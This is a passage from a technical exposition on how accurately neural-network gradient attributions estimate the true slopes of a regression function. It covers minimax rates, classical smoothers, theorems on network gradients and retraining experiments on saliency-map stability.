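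Substituting $h$ into the two gaps gives Stone's rates. Slopes have the slower rate because a bump can be very low and still have fairly steep sides. With one input, $s = 2$ and 10,000 observations, the bump is about 0.16 wide and 0.025 high, and its slope is about 0.16, ignoring constants. With ten inputs, the bump is 0.52 wide and 0.27 high, with a slope of 0.52. A hundred times more data would reduce that slope only to 0.37.

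The sine wave in the first section was a flaw in the fitted function, and assuming smoothness was enough to rule it out. But this bump satisfies the smoothness assumption and could be a real feature of $f_0$, so a better fitting method would not solve the problem.

At $s = 1$ the exponent for slopes is zero. A bump of width $h$ and height $h$ has a slope of about 1 however small $h$ is, so in the worst case no amount of data is enough to estimate the slope reliably. Stone's theorem for slopes therefore requires $s > 1$. Günther and colleagues found a similar boundary for networks, in that a network's exact gradient is uninformative to a reader who knows only that the slopes are bounded.

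### How much more data a slope needs

For $s = 2$, halving the error takes $2^{(4+d)/2}$ times as much data for values and $2^{4+d}$ times as much for slopes:

| Number of inputs | Values | Slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 times | 32 times |
| 5 | 23 times | 512 times |
| 10 | 128 times | 16,384 times |
| 20 | 4,096 times | 16.8 million times |

The figure of 16,384 comes from halving both the bias of the slope and the effect of noise on it. Halving the bias requires a window half as wide, which in ten dimensions contains only one in 1,024 of the observations that were in the old one. Dividing by half the step also doubles the effect of the noise. To bring that effect down to half its old level, the noise in the averages has to fall to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many observations in the window as before. The whole sample therefore has to grow by a factor of 1,024 × 16 = 16,384. For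 values, the window only has to shrink by a factor of $\sqrt 2$ to halve the bias, because the bias is of order $h^2$.

Statisticians call this growth in the demand for data the curse of dimensionality. It affects values as well, but slopes suffer more.

The table ignores constants, so it does not show how large the error is for a particular dataset. If the noise is low and $f_0$ bends little, a few hundred observations may give a good slope estimate. The rates also describe the hardest functions in a very broad class. If $f_0$ is linear and the analyst knows it, halving the error in a slope takes only four times the data for any fixed number of inputs. Greater smoothness also reduces the data needed. With ten inputs and $s = 6$, halving the error in a slope takes about 21 times the data instead of 16,384 times. If only a few of the inputs are relevant, their number can sometimes replace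 $d$ in the exponent.

The problem can be harder than the table suggests where inputs are sparse. Stone assumes that the density of the inputs near $x_0$ lies between two positive constants, and he expects that the rate probably can't be achieved if the density falls to zero there. An attribution for an unusual patient may therefore be much less accurate than one for a typical patient. The assumption is doubtful everywhere for photographs, because realistic images are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values. If changing only one pixel produces an image that never occurs, there are no data on the average outcome there, and the slope of $f_0$ in that direction may be undefined.

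A slope is easier to estimate when the experimenter can choose where to measure the function, which a scientist with a fixed collection of retinal photographs cannot do. *Gradient-free stochastic optimization of derivatives under strong convexity* (2026) analyses an algorithm that queries a noisy function at pairs of points it chooses. The algorithm faces the same trade-off between bias and variance, but the number of input variables appears only as a multiplying factor in its error bound and does not affect the exponent on the number of queries.

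### Classical estimators

Besides difference quotients, statisticians have three standard methods for estimating slopes. Local polynomial regression is a refined version of Stone's estimator. At each point $x$, it chooses coefficients to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n K\!\left(\frac{X_i - x}{h}\right)\big(Y_i - \beta_0 - \beta_1(X_i - x) - \cdots - \beta_p(X_i - x)^p\big)^2,$$

where the weights $K$ decline with distance. The estimate of the value is $\beta_0$ and the estimate of the slope is $\beta_1$. As De Brabanter and colleagues point out, $\beta_1$ generally differs from the slope of the fitted curve, because the method fits a new polynomial at every $x$.

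A smoothing spline fits one curve to all the data and penalises it for bending. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)^2 + \gamma\int f''(x)^2\,dx,$$

and a larger $\gamma$ gives a smoother curve. Kernel ridge regression replaces the integral with a more general measure of roughness, which depends on a kernel that the analyst chooses, and calls its tuning parameter $\lambda$. With both methods, the analyst can differentiate the fitted curve to get a plug-in estimate of the slope.

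De Brabanter and colleagues warn that differentiating a fitted curve works well only if the curve is an extremely good estimate of $f_0$. They also acknowledge that splines can achieve Stone's rate for derivatives, so this plug-in approach can work, but its success depends on the amount of smoothing.

### When one tuning serves both

Stone's estimator uses a window of the same order for values and slopes, but according to much of the literature, the best tuning depends on which of the two the analyst wants. De Brabanter and colleagues cite a 1990 proof by Wahba and Wang that this holds for smoothing splines. *Naive Penalized Spline Estimators of Derivatives* (2022) makes a similar point about cubic local polynomials, where a naive slope estimate smooths too little.

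These claims are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how smooth $f_0$ is. In the middle of the data, a local cubic fit estimates the value with bias of order $h^4$ and variance of order $1/(nh)$, so the best window for the value shrinks like $n^{-1/9}$. If $f_0$ has a fifth derivative, part of the bias in the slope cancels between the two sides of the window, and the rest is also of order $h^4$. The variance of the slope is of order $1/(nh^3)$, so the best window for the slope is wider, of order $n^{-1/11}$.

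Estimating the slope with the window chosen for values gives an error of order $n^{-1/3}$, which is Stone's rate for $s = 4$. The wider window gives $n^{-4/11}$, his rate for $s = 5$. Using the same window for both is therefore good enough for the worst functions with four derivatives, but it doesn't take advantage of the extra smoothness of functions with five.

In *On the Estimation of Derivatives Using Plug-in KRR Estimators*, Liu and Li (2020) prove that a single choice of $\lambda$ in kernel ridge regression gives the best convergence rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for the value and for every derivative that the smoothness of $f_0$ allows. Their example has one input, spread evenly over an interval, and a kernel that matches the smoothness of $f_0$.

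The result is easiest to understand if $f_0$ is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Kernel ridge regression keeps the slow waves and suppresses those above a cutoff frequency, which depends on $\lambda$. Taking the slope multiplies each wave by its frequency. Around the cutoff, the remaining noise and the lost signal therefore grow by the same factor, so the same cutoff is best for estimating both the value and the slope.

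Liu and Li also ran simulations with 500 observations of two curves, using the same parameters for every derivative. For the slopes, one of their two kernels had the lowest median error on one curve, and the other kernel did best on the other. For third derivatives, the smoothing spline did much worse than either kernel, but it ran mostly on default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

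The analyst doesn't know $s$ and must use the data to choose the amount of smoothing. Goldenshluger and Nemirovski, in *On Spatial Adaptive Estimation of Nonparametric Regression*, show that an estimator with an automatically adjusted window can estimate a value or a derivative at a point with an error within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Cross-validation is more common, but it compares predictions with held-out outcomes, so it is insensitive to errors in the slope. Liu and De Brabanter caution that it can be a poor guide for derivatives.

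Neural networks have practical advantages over the classical methods. Ding, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Deep Sobolev Regression*, note that local polynomials and splines need a great deal of computation when there are many inputs, as does kernel ridge regression when there are many observations. But a network is trained on the same noisy outcomes, so Stone's lower bound applies to it too. The rate that Ding and colleagues prove for their network's slopes is slower than Stone's.

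## When does a network that predicts well also have the right gradient?

A trained network may estimate slopes much less accurately than Stone's rates allow. As the sine wave in the first section showed, accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate slopes unless the curvature of the prediction error is also limited. Most theorems about neural networks limit only the size of the error.

### From values to slopes

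Move one feature while the others stay fixed, and let $e(x) = \hat f(x) - f_0(x)$ be the prediction error along the way. Suppose that $e$ is never larger than $\delta$ in size and that its second derivative is never larger than $M$. If $e$ has a slope of $v > 0$ at $x$, the slope is still at least $v - Mt$ after a step of length $t$. Over a step of length $h$ the error therefore rises by at least $vh - Mh^2/2$. It cannot rise by more than $2\delta$, the distance from $-\delta$ to $\delta$, so

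$$v \le \frac{2\delta}{h} + \frac{Mh}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $h = 2\sqrt{\delta/M}$. The same argument works for negative slopes, which gives

$$|e'(x)| \le 2\sqrt{\delta M}.$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ and $M = 1$, the slope error is at most 0.2. The step $h$ is also 0.2, so the two limits must hold for at least that distance on one side of $x$.

If $M$ stays fixed while $\delta$ shrinks to zero, consistent predictions imply consistent slopes. For functions with two bounded derivatives, the inequality even implies that if the predictions converge at the best possible rate, the slopes do too, because Stone's rate for slopes, $n^{-1/(4+d)}$, is the square root of his rate for values, $n^{-2/(4+d)}$. For the sine wave, $\delta$ is 0.01 but $M$ is one million, so the bound on the slope error is 200. This bound is correct, since the largest actual error is 100, but it is too large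 to be useful.

Both $M$ and $\delta$ are hard to establish in practice. $M$ has to bound the curvature of both the network and $f_0$, but an engineer can measure only the network's. A test on held-out data may not confirm that $\delta$ is small, because noise in the outcomes can hide small prediction errors, as it hid the sine wave.

The theorems about networks limit the average squared error, not the largest error. Integration by parts gives a version of the inequality for averages. If $e$ or its slope is zero at both ends of the interval, then

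$$\int e'(x)^2\,dx = -\int e(x)\,e''(x)\,dx \le \left(\int e(x)^2\,dx\right)^{1/2}\left(\int e''(x)^2\,dx\right)^{1/2}.$$

On an interval of length 1, a root mean square prediction error of 0.01 and a root mean square second derivative of 1 therefore give a root mean square slope error of at most 0.1. But an attribution concerns a single input, and the slope error there can be much larger than the average.

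### Linear pieces

A ReLU network has no second derivative at the edges between its facets, so no finite $M$ exists for the network as a whole. Within a facet only $f_0$ bends. Let $\ell$ be the length of one linear piece in the direction of the feature, and let $M$ now stand for the largest curvature of $f_0$ alone. The error changes by at most $2\delta$ across the piece, so the average slope error is at most $2\delta/\ell$. The slope error at any point on the piece differs from this average by at most $M\ell$. Therefore

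$$|e'(x)| \le \frac{2\delta}{\ell} + M\ell.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $M = 1$, the bound is about 0.28 for a piece of length 0.14. The same bound holds for longer pieces, because the argument applies to any part of them that has this length. The bound rises to 2 for $\ell = 0.01$ and to 20 for $\ell = 0.001$. Errors this large can occur. For example, if $f_0(x) = x$ and the network zigzags between $x - 0.01$ and $x + 0.01$ with pieces of length 0.001, its slopes alternate between 21 and −19.

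Deep networks can produce such zigzags with very few units. Two ReLUs are enough for the tent function

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12),$$

which climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the result into a second copy of $T$ gives two tents side by side, and each further copy doubles the number again. Ten layers, with 20 ReLUs in total, produce 1,024 linear pieces. Multiplied by 0.01, this zigzag changes the predictions by at most 0.01 but the slopes by about 10. Training need not produce anything of the kind, but the architecture does not rule it out.

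Short linear pieces don't prevent the gradient from being accurate if the prediction error shrinks faster than their length. For example, a ReLU network can join points on the curve of $f_0$ with straight lines. If the points are $\ell$ apart, the prediction error is at most $M\ell^2/8$ and the slope error is at most $M\ell/2$. With $\ell = 0.01$ and $M = 1$, these bounds are 0.0000125 and 0.005. Ding and colleagues cite results in which the gradient norm of deep ReLU networks goes to infinity as they approximate a function more closely. That cannot be true of every ReLU approximation, because a straight line between two points on a curve is never steeper than the steepest part of the curve between them.

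### Approximation, prediction and slopes

Mathematicians knew long before deep learning became common that networks are flexible enough to have the right gradient. In *Neural network representation and learning of mappings and their derivatives*, White, Hornik and colleagues discuss theorems showing that networks can approximate an arbitrary mapping and its derivatives as accurately as desired. These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that someone with $n$ noisy outcomes will find them.

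The best-known theorem on how well ReLU networks predict after being fitted to data comes from Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*. He assumes that $f_0$ is a chain of simpler functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. For example, if $f_0$ is a sum of $d$ smooth functions of one input each, the mean squared prediction error shrinks like $n^{-2s/(2s+1)}$ up to logarithms, whatever the number of inputs. The network has to be sparse, with most of its weights equal to zero, and its depth should grow like $\log n$. Its training error has to be close to the lowest that any network of the same kind could reach. Schmidt-Hieber shows that the condition on training error is both necessary and sufficient for the near-optimal rate, but he leaves open whether stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm,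 meets it.

A network can satisfy all these conditions and still have useless slopes. Suppose we add to a suitable network a tent zigzag with about $n$ pieces, as high as the prediction error that the theorem allows. The zigzag needs only on the order of $\log n$ extra units and raises the training error by no more than the theorem allows, so the predictions keep their near-optimal rate. But the allowed prediction error shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt n$, so with about $n$ pieces the zigzag's slopes grow at least like $\sqrt n$.

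More recent work analyzes the training algorithm instead of relying on the assumption about training error. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, proves a nearly optimal prediction rate when gradient descent trains all the weights of a network with more weights than data points. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, bring the rate to within a logarithmic factor of the minimax rate. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) extends the same approach to dependent observations.

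The procedure that Kohler and colleagues analyse is unusual:

1. The network uses the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ in place of the ReLU. Its output weights start at zero and its other weights start at random values.
2. Before training, each unit after the first hidden layer keeps its connections to only $r$ randomly chosen units in the layer below.
3. Gradient descent then takes steps of size at most $1/n$, and it stops once the step sizes add up to about 1.

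Even with a single input and a function with two derivatives, the theorem requires $r$ to be at least 36 and the number of units per layer to grow faster than $n^{1162}$. In their simulations, Kohler and colleagues used 2,000 units per layer and $r = 8$, far outside these conditions. With 400 observations, the network predicted about as well as a smoothing spline. They did not measure slopes, and the simulated curve has no slope at one point, where it jumps from 1.125 to 0.625.

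The logistic function is smooth, so these networks have second derivatives, but this does not give a useful $M$. A logistic unit with an input weight of $a$ can have a slope of $a/4$ and a second derivative of almost $a^2/10$. In the theorem, the initial input weights come from a range that widens as $n$ grows, and some of the simulations used ranges of ±500 or more. The units' second derivatives may mostly cancel when summed, but the theorem does not guarantee this. If someone proved that the network's second derivatives stay bounded, the inequality for averages would turn the prediction rate into Stone's rate for slopes for functions with two derivatives, apart from logarithmic factors and problems at the boundary.

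Kohler and colleagues also prove a faster rate for inputs that lie close to a surface with $d^*$ dimensions, with $d^*$ replacing $d$ in the exponent. This faster rate helps predictions more than gradients. If two features are always equal in the data, the functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $100x_1 - 99x_2$ give the same predictions, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99).

To use an attribution as evidence about the data, a scientist needs a theorem that the network's derivatives converge to those of the true function. Gallant and White (1992) prove one for networks with a single hidden layer in *On Learning the Derivatives of an Unknown Mapping With Multilayer Feedforward Networks*. They show that least-squares estimates are strongly consistent in a Sobolev norm, which measures errors in derivatives as well as values, provided that the number of hidden units grows with the training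 set. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed for a given accuracy. It also assumes that training finds the least-squares fit, but gradient descent may stop at other weights.

### When ordinary training limits the bends

In one simple case, training itself controls the curvature. *How Implicit Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte, 2019) studies networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLUs, where the hidden layer's weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights are trained. For such networks, penalizing the squared output weights amounts to penalizing the second derivative of the fitted function.

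Gradient descent has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. If the weights start near zero and training runs to the end, the network approaches a smooth spline through all the training points as the number of hidden units grows. Its slopes then reflect the noise in the outcomes. If training stops early, the network corresponds to a smoothing spline, with the stopping time as the smoothing parameter. Smoothing splines can reach Stone's rate for derivatives, so there is good reason to expect accurate slopes if training stops at the right time.

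The result does not automatically carry over to ordinary deep networks, which have many inputs and trained weights in every layer. Heiss and colleagues present it as a starting point for understanding more general cases.

### Training with a penalty on slopes

Ding and colleagues change the training objective so that they can prove a rate for the slopes. Their method, SDORE (for "semi-supervised deep Sobolev regressor"), minimises

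$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \big\|\nabla f(Z_i)\big\|^2.$$

The first term is the usual squared error on the labelled data. The second is the average squared length of the input gradient at $m$ further inputs $Z_i$, which need no labels. A larger $\lambda$ gives a flatter function.

The networks use the squared ReLU, called ReQU, as their activation. Ding and colleagues chose it because the objective contains derivatives of the network, which are continuous with ReQU but not with ReLU.

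A fine wiggle greatly increases the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the sine wave from the first section would add only 0.00005 to the squared error but about 25 to the penalty, because its mean squared slope is 5,000. The penalty also flattens real features of $f_0$. With unlimited data and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, minimizing this objective multiplies any wave $\cos(kx)$ in $f_0$ that is level at both ends by $1/(1 + \lambda k^2)$. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the slow wave $\cos(\pi x)$ loses about 5% of its height and slope.

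The error in the slopes therefore has two parts. The flattening contributes a squared error of order $\lambda$. The errors from finite data and from the limited size of the network contribute about $n^{-2s/(d+4s)}/\lambda$, if the size of the network grows at the right speed. The two are equal at $\lambda = n^{-s/(d+4s)}$, and this gives the main result. Up to logarithms,

$$E\,\big\|\nabla \hat f - \nabla f_0\big\|^2 \le C\, n^{-s/(d+4s)},$$

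where the left-hand side is an average over inputs. The minimax rate for the same quantity is $n^{-2(s-1)/(d+2s)}$. The table shows how much more data each rate requires to halve the root mean square slope error, ignoring logarithms:

| Number of inputs | Smoothness order | SDORE's guarantee | Minimax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 512 times | 32 times |
| 5 | 2 | 8,192 times | 512 times |
| 10 | 2 | 262,144 times | 16,384 times |
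| 10 | 6 | 2,580 times | 21 times |

Extra smoothness improves SDORE's guarantee much less, because the exponent never exceeds 1/4 however smooth $f_0$ is. The guarantee is only an upper bound on the error, so the method may do better in practice.

Ding and colleagues describe SDORE as, to their knowledge, the first neural network method proven to estimate both a regression function and its gradient. Gallant and White had earlier proved that networks with a single hidden layer can estimate both consistently. The newer paper's contribution is a convergence rate for deep networks.

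The best $\lambda$ for predictions is rather different. Ding and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ of order $n^{-2s/(d+2s)}$ gives the minimax rate for values, but for slopes they prove only that the average squared gradient stays bounded. A bounded gradient does not ensure that the slopes converge. In their example, the functions $\sin(nx)/n$ approach zero while their slopes continue to oscillate between −1 and 1. With one input, $s = 2$ and 10,000 observations, the $\lambda$ for slopes is about 200 times the $\lambda$ for values, ignoring constants and logarithms. An analyst who uses cross-validation may therefore choose a $\lambda$ too small for the guarantee on slopes. For kernel ridge regression in Liu and Li's setting, the same tuning works for both values and slopes. The difference between the two $\lambda$s in SDORE could come partly from the method of proof.

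### Conditions of the theorem

The proof assumes that the noise has no heavy tails and that $f_0$ and the networks are bounded. The unlabelled inputs can follow a different distribution from the labelled ones, as long as neither distribution is much denser than the other anywhere. The density of the unlabelled inputs must also be reasonably smooth. The version with finitely many unlabelled inputs also requires the networks' slopes to stay below a fixed limit. The number of unlabelled inputs can be modest, since the extra error from sampling them is already smaller than the main term when $m = n$.

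A more restrictive condition is that $f_0$ has zero slope at the boundary of the input region, in the direction perpendicular to it. Even the straight line $f_0(x) = x$ on the interval from 0 to 1 violates this. The assumption affects the rate, although Ding and colleagues say it loses no generality. For the straight line, the best function under the penalty is level at both ends and takes a distance of about $\sqrt\lambda$ to reach the right slope. The mean squared slope error is then about $\sqrt\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, even with unlimited data. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the root mean square error is 0.27, nearly all of it close to the ends. In the middle of the interval, the slope is correct to within 0.002.

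Their one-dimensional simulation uses a curve whose slope is exactly zero at both ends. With 40 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points, an ordinary least-squares network matched the values well overall, but its slopes were inaccurate and unstable near the ends. SDORE followed both the values and the slopes, though its larger slope errors were also near the ends. This is encouraging, but a single curve with one input can't show how the method behaves with hundreds of features.

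The theorem does not apply to most trained networks. They use ReLUs or other activations, and their training objective does not penalise input gradients. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, may reduce these gradients, but the theorem does not cover it. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, a loss for predicted probabilities, instead of squared error. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network for the objective within a class whose size depends on the unknown smoothness of $f_0$, but stochastic gradient descent does not guarantee this. Users therefore cannot cite SDORE's rate to support gradient attributions from an ordinary network, although the network's gradients may still be accurate.

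### Networks that fit the noise

Large networks can often fit every training outcome, including the noise. Researchers call this benign overfitting if the predictions still approach $f_0$ as $n$ grows. The slopes of such a fit may still be inaccurate. With one input variable, any curve through all the data points has an average slope between two neighbouring points equal to the difference in their outcomes divided by the difference in their inputs. When the inputs are close together, this ratio is mostly noise.

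The curve can reach the required average by running smoothly from one outcome to the next, but then its slopes are wrong almost everywhere. Its predictions are also wrong, because the noise in each outcome affects the whole gap around it. The curve can instead stay close to $f_0$ across most of the gap and reach each noisy outcome with a narrow spike.

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, prove that the smooth option is never benign when the number of inputs stays fixed. Their result covers functions whose training error is below the noise level by a constant fraction, even if the fit is not perfect. They measure smoothness with a Sobolev norm, which adds up the squared sizes of a function and its derivatives up to some order. If this norm is at most a constant multiple of the smallest possible for a function through all the outcomes, the prediction error does not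 shrink to zero, because the function must miss $f_0$ by a constant amount at a constant fraction of the $n$ training points. Without sharp spikes, each miss extends over a region with a volume of about $1/n$, so the misses add up to a constant error.

The theorem also covers very wide ReLU networks when training them is equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel. The predictions of such networks are statistically inconsistent if their training error falls below the noise level. Early stopping or enough regularisation avoids this problem. Haas and colleagues leave networks that learn new features during training to future work.

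Consistent overfitting therefore requires large derivatives, but these may be confined to a tiny part of the input space. Suppose that 1,000 training inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and that each outcome differs from $f_0$ by 0.1. Let the fitted function equal $f_0$ except for triangular spikes that reach the training outcomes and extend 0.00001 to either side of each training input. The root mean square prediction error is only 0.008, and the slope is exactly right at 98% of inputs. On the sides of the spikes the slope is off by 10,000, so the root mean square slope error is about 1,400. An attribution for a new case would probably be accurate, but one for a slightly altered training example could be meaningless.

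### Which derivatives have to be large?

The norm in the main theorem has an order between $d/2$ and $3d/4$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so it does not measure the first derivative specifically. With one input, it involves only between a half and three quarters of a derivative, under a definition that allows fractional orders. With ten inputs, it involves derivatives of order five or more. A function can have a huge norm of this order and still have small first derivatives almost everywhere.

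A calculation with spikes shows how much the number of inputs matters. Give each of $n$ spikes a height of $\sigma$ and a radius of $w$, small enough that they do not overlap. The slope on a spike is $\sigma/w$, and the spike occupies a volume of order $w^d$. The mean squared slope error is then of order

$$n\,w^d\left(\frac{\sigma}{w}\right)^2 = \sigma^2\, n\, w^{d-2}.$$

Narrowing the spikes increases this error with one input, doesn't change it with two, and shrinks it toward zero with three or more. With ten inputs, 10,000 training points, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $w = 0.1$, the root mean square slope error is below 0.002, even though the slope on the spikes is 1. In higher dimensions, a network could therefore fit all the noise and still have nearly the right gradient at almost every input.

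Fine oscillation across the whole input space would damage attributions more than spikes would. A network cannot fit the noise this way, because oscillations high enough to reach the noisy outcomes everywhere would also ruin the predictions. But the definition of benign overfitting allows additional, smaller oscillations between the training inputs. If their height shrinks to zero as the training set grows, the predictions remain consistent, but the slopes can be wrong at a typical input.

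Haas and colleagues produced spikes in a network's fitted function by adding a tiny, fast sine wave to the ReLU. The wave had a height of 0.014 but changed the slope of the activation by up to 1.4, more than the ReLU's own slope of 1. They trained networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points on a circle. An ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully, while the modified network fitted the noisy outcomes and came close to the lowest possible test error. Every unit oscillated everywhere, but the units' sine waves reinforced each other at the training points and largely cancelled in between, so the fitted function had local spikes.

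This test concerned function values, and a small ripple left over between the training points would hardly affect those but could have a steep slope. Haas and colleagues also put the trained weights into a network with plain ReLUs, which removed the spikes and left the smooth part of the fit. Someone using such a network to learn about $f_0$ would do better to differentiate this smooth part than the full function that makes the predictions. An engineer debugging the network needs the gradient of the full function, because the spikes are part of what the network computes.

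## How much do attributions change when the network is retrained?

The theorems in the previous section do not establish how accurate the gradients of an ordinary trained network are. Retraining the network provides part of the answer, even though $f_0$ is unknown. If networks trained in the same way have different gradients at the same input, at most one of those gradients can equal the gradient of $f_0$, and the spread between them measures the variance part of the error.

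### Thirty networks with similar accuracy

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The copies differed only in their random initial weights and training batches, and their validation accuracy ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%. For every validation image, they computed the gradient of the raw class score rather than the class probability, because the probability's gradient vanishes as the probability approaches 0 or 1.

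For each pixel $j$, let $\mu_j$ be the average attribution over the retrained networks and $\sigma_j$ its standard deviation. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of an image is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}}.$$

Woerl and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other architectures and with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. Their average SNRs were:

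| Method | CIFAR-10: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Imagenette: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
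| LIME | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GradCAM, intermediate layer | 0.61 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| GradCAM, top layer | 0.82 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline, instead of gradients, back through the network. GradCAM weights the feature maps of a hidden layer by the average gradient of the class score and adds them up into a coarse heat map. Only GradCAM exceeded a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 1. For the plain gradient, the noise was always larger than the signal. The SNR varied between images but was unrelated to the quality of the network's prediction, so a confident prediction does not imply a stable map.

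The SNR compares maps pixel by pixel, so two gradients that highlight the same object with different speckle get a low SNR even if a person would read them the same way. Woerl and colleagues checked this with a measure of structural similarity on four photographs, and the methods ranked in much the same order. When they looked at the maps for a photograph of a golf ball, the areas that single networks highlighted barely overlapped with the average map, but the researchers had picked their examples to show large differences.

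GradCAM's advantage is partly an artefact of the measure. The method normally sets negative values to zero, so positive and negative values can't cancel out when its maps are averaged. Maps of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have an SNR of about 1.7, even though the maps are unrelated. A top-layer map is also very coarse, with only 4 × 4 cells for ResNet18 on images of this size.

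### What a ratio of 0.59 means

Write the map of one network as $A = \mu + e$, where the noise $e$ averages to zero over retrainings. The average squared length of the map, or its energy, is $\|\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma\|^2$. If the noise in two networks is independent, the only part their maps share is $\mu$. The shared fraction of the energy is

$$r = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma\|^2} = \frac{\text{SNR}^2}{1 + \text{SNR}^2} = \frac{0.59^2}{1 + 0.59^2} \approx 0.26.$$

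The maps of two retrained networks have about 26% of their energy in common, and the other 74% is specific to one training run. For SHAP on the same networks, the shared part is about 13%. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from published SNRs, which are averages over many images.

The ratio also limits how well a single map can estimate the gradient of $f_0$. Suppose there is no bias, so $\mu$ equals the true gradient. The mean squared error of one network's map is then $\|\sigma\|^2$, which is 2.9 times $\|\mu\|^2$. A blank map, with a score of zero for every pixel, would have an error of only $\|\mu\|^2$, so the single map is the worse estimate. It still contains some information, since multiplying all its scores by 0.26 would reduce its error to 0.74 times $\|\mu\|^2$.

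Even these SNRs are slightly too high. An average over 30 networks still contains one thirtieth of the noise energy, so pure noise would appear to have an SNR of about 0.18. Correcting for this lowers 0.59 to 0.56 and lowers the smallest entry in the table, SHAP with VGG19 on CIFAR-10, from 0.25 to 0.17.

### Where the training noise comes from

Woerl and colleagues studied the effect of architecture by training 20 networks for each of many small designs on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The designs had one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. The SNR grew roughly with the square root of the network's width, as it would if the network averaged over many independent paths. Each added layer lowered the SNR. The largest drop came from adding ReLUs or max-pooling, a non-linear step that keeps only the largest value in each small region.

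The most stable networks were linear ones whose training problem was convex, so gradient descent couldn't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Their SNR was still finite, meaning that their attributions varied between training runs, possibly because training stopped short of the minimum. Woerl and colleagues could not determine whether non-linear networks are noisier because they end up in different minima or because they amplify small numerical differences.

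Sharp corners in the activation function do not seem to be the main cause. The VGG19 networks on Imagenette used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and their SNR of 0.59 was about the same as that of ResNet18 with ReLUs. However, this compares two different architectures, and the paper reports no results for VGG19 with ReLUs on the same images.

In a separate experiment, ResNet18s with random initial weights had an SNR of 0.694, and networks that all started from the same weights had an SNR of 0.830. Any pattern left on the maps by shared starting weights counts as signal. The shared energy rose from about 33% to 41%, so the initial weights account for roughly 8 of the 67 percentage points of noise, and the order of the training batches would account for most of the rest. This estimate is rough because another set of starting weights might give a different figure.

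The training method also matters. Woerl and colleagues had used a fast training schedule, so they repeated the main experiment with ordinary stochastic gradient descent to check that the result was not an artefact of that schedule. The SNR was 0.79, so the noise still exceeded the signal. They describe this SNR as similar to the original, but it corresponds to 38% of shared energy instead of 26%.

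### Averaging over networks

The average of $m$ independent maps has the same signal as a single map but only $1/m$ of the noise variance, so its SNR is $\sqrt m$ times as high. To raise the SNR from 0.59 to 3, an analyst needs

$$m = \left(\frac{3}{0.59}\right)^2 \approx 26$$

networks. SHAP would need 61 networks and top-layer GradCAM only two, if its SNR of 2.36 is taken at face value. Two separate groups of 26 networks would produce average gradients with 90% of their energy in common.

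Because differentiation is linear, the average of the networks' plain gradients is exactly the gradient of their average output. A hospital that predicts with the average of 26 networks could therefore average their gradient maps to get the exact gradient of the model it uses, and this map would change little if it retrained all 26. But it would have to train and run 26 networks instead of one.

Averaging over retrained networks estimates the mean for the training procedure but does not remove the procedure's bias. Woerl and colleagues point out that this bias includes errors from the choice of architecture and training settings. Their networks were also all trained on the same dataset, so any error caused by an unrepresentative sample remains too.

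Training each network on a different resample of the data can show how much the attribution maps depend on the sample. But *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a paper on disagreement between medical classifiers, cites evidence that ensembles predict better when every network trains on the full dataset. The ensemble that predicts best may therefore give no information about how much the maps depend on the sample.

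### Changing the training data

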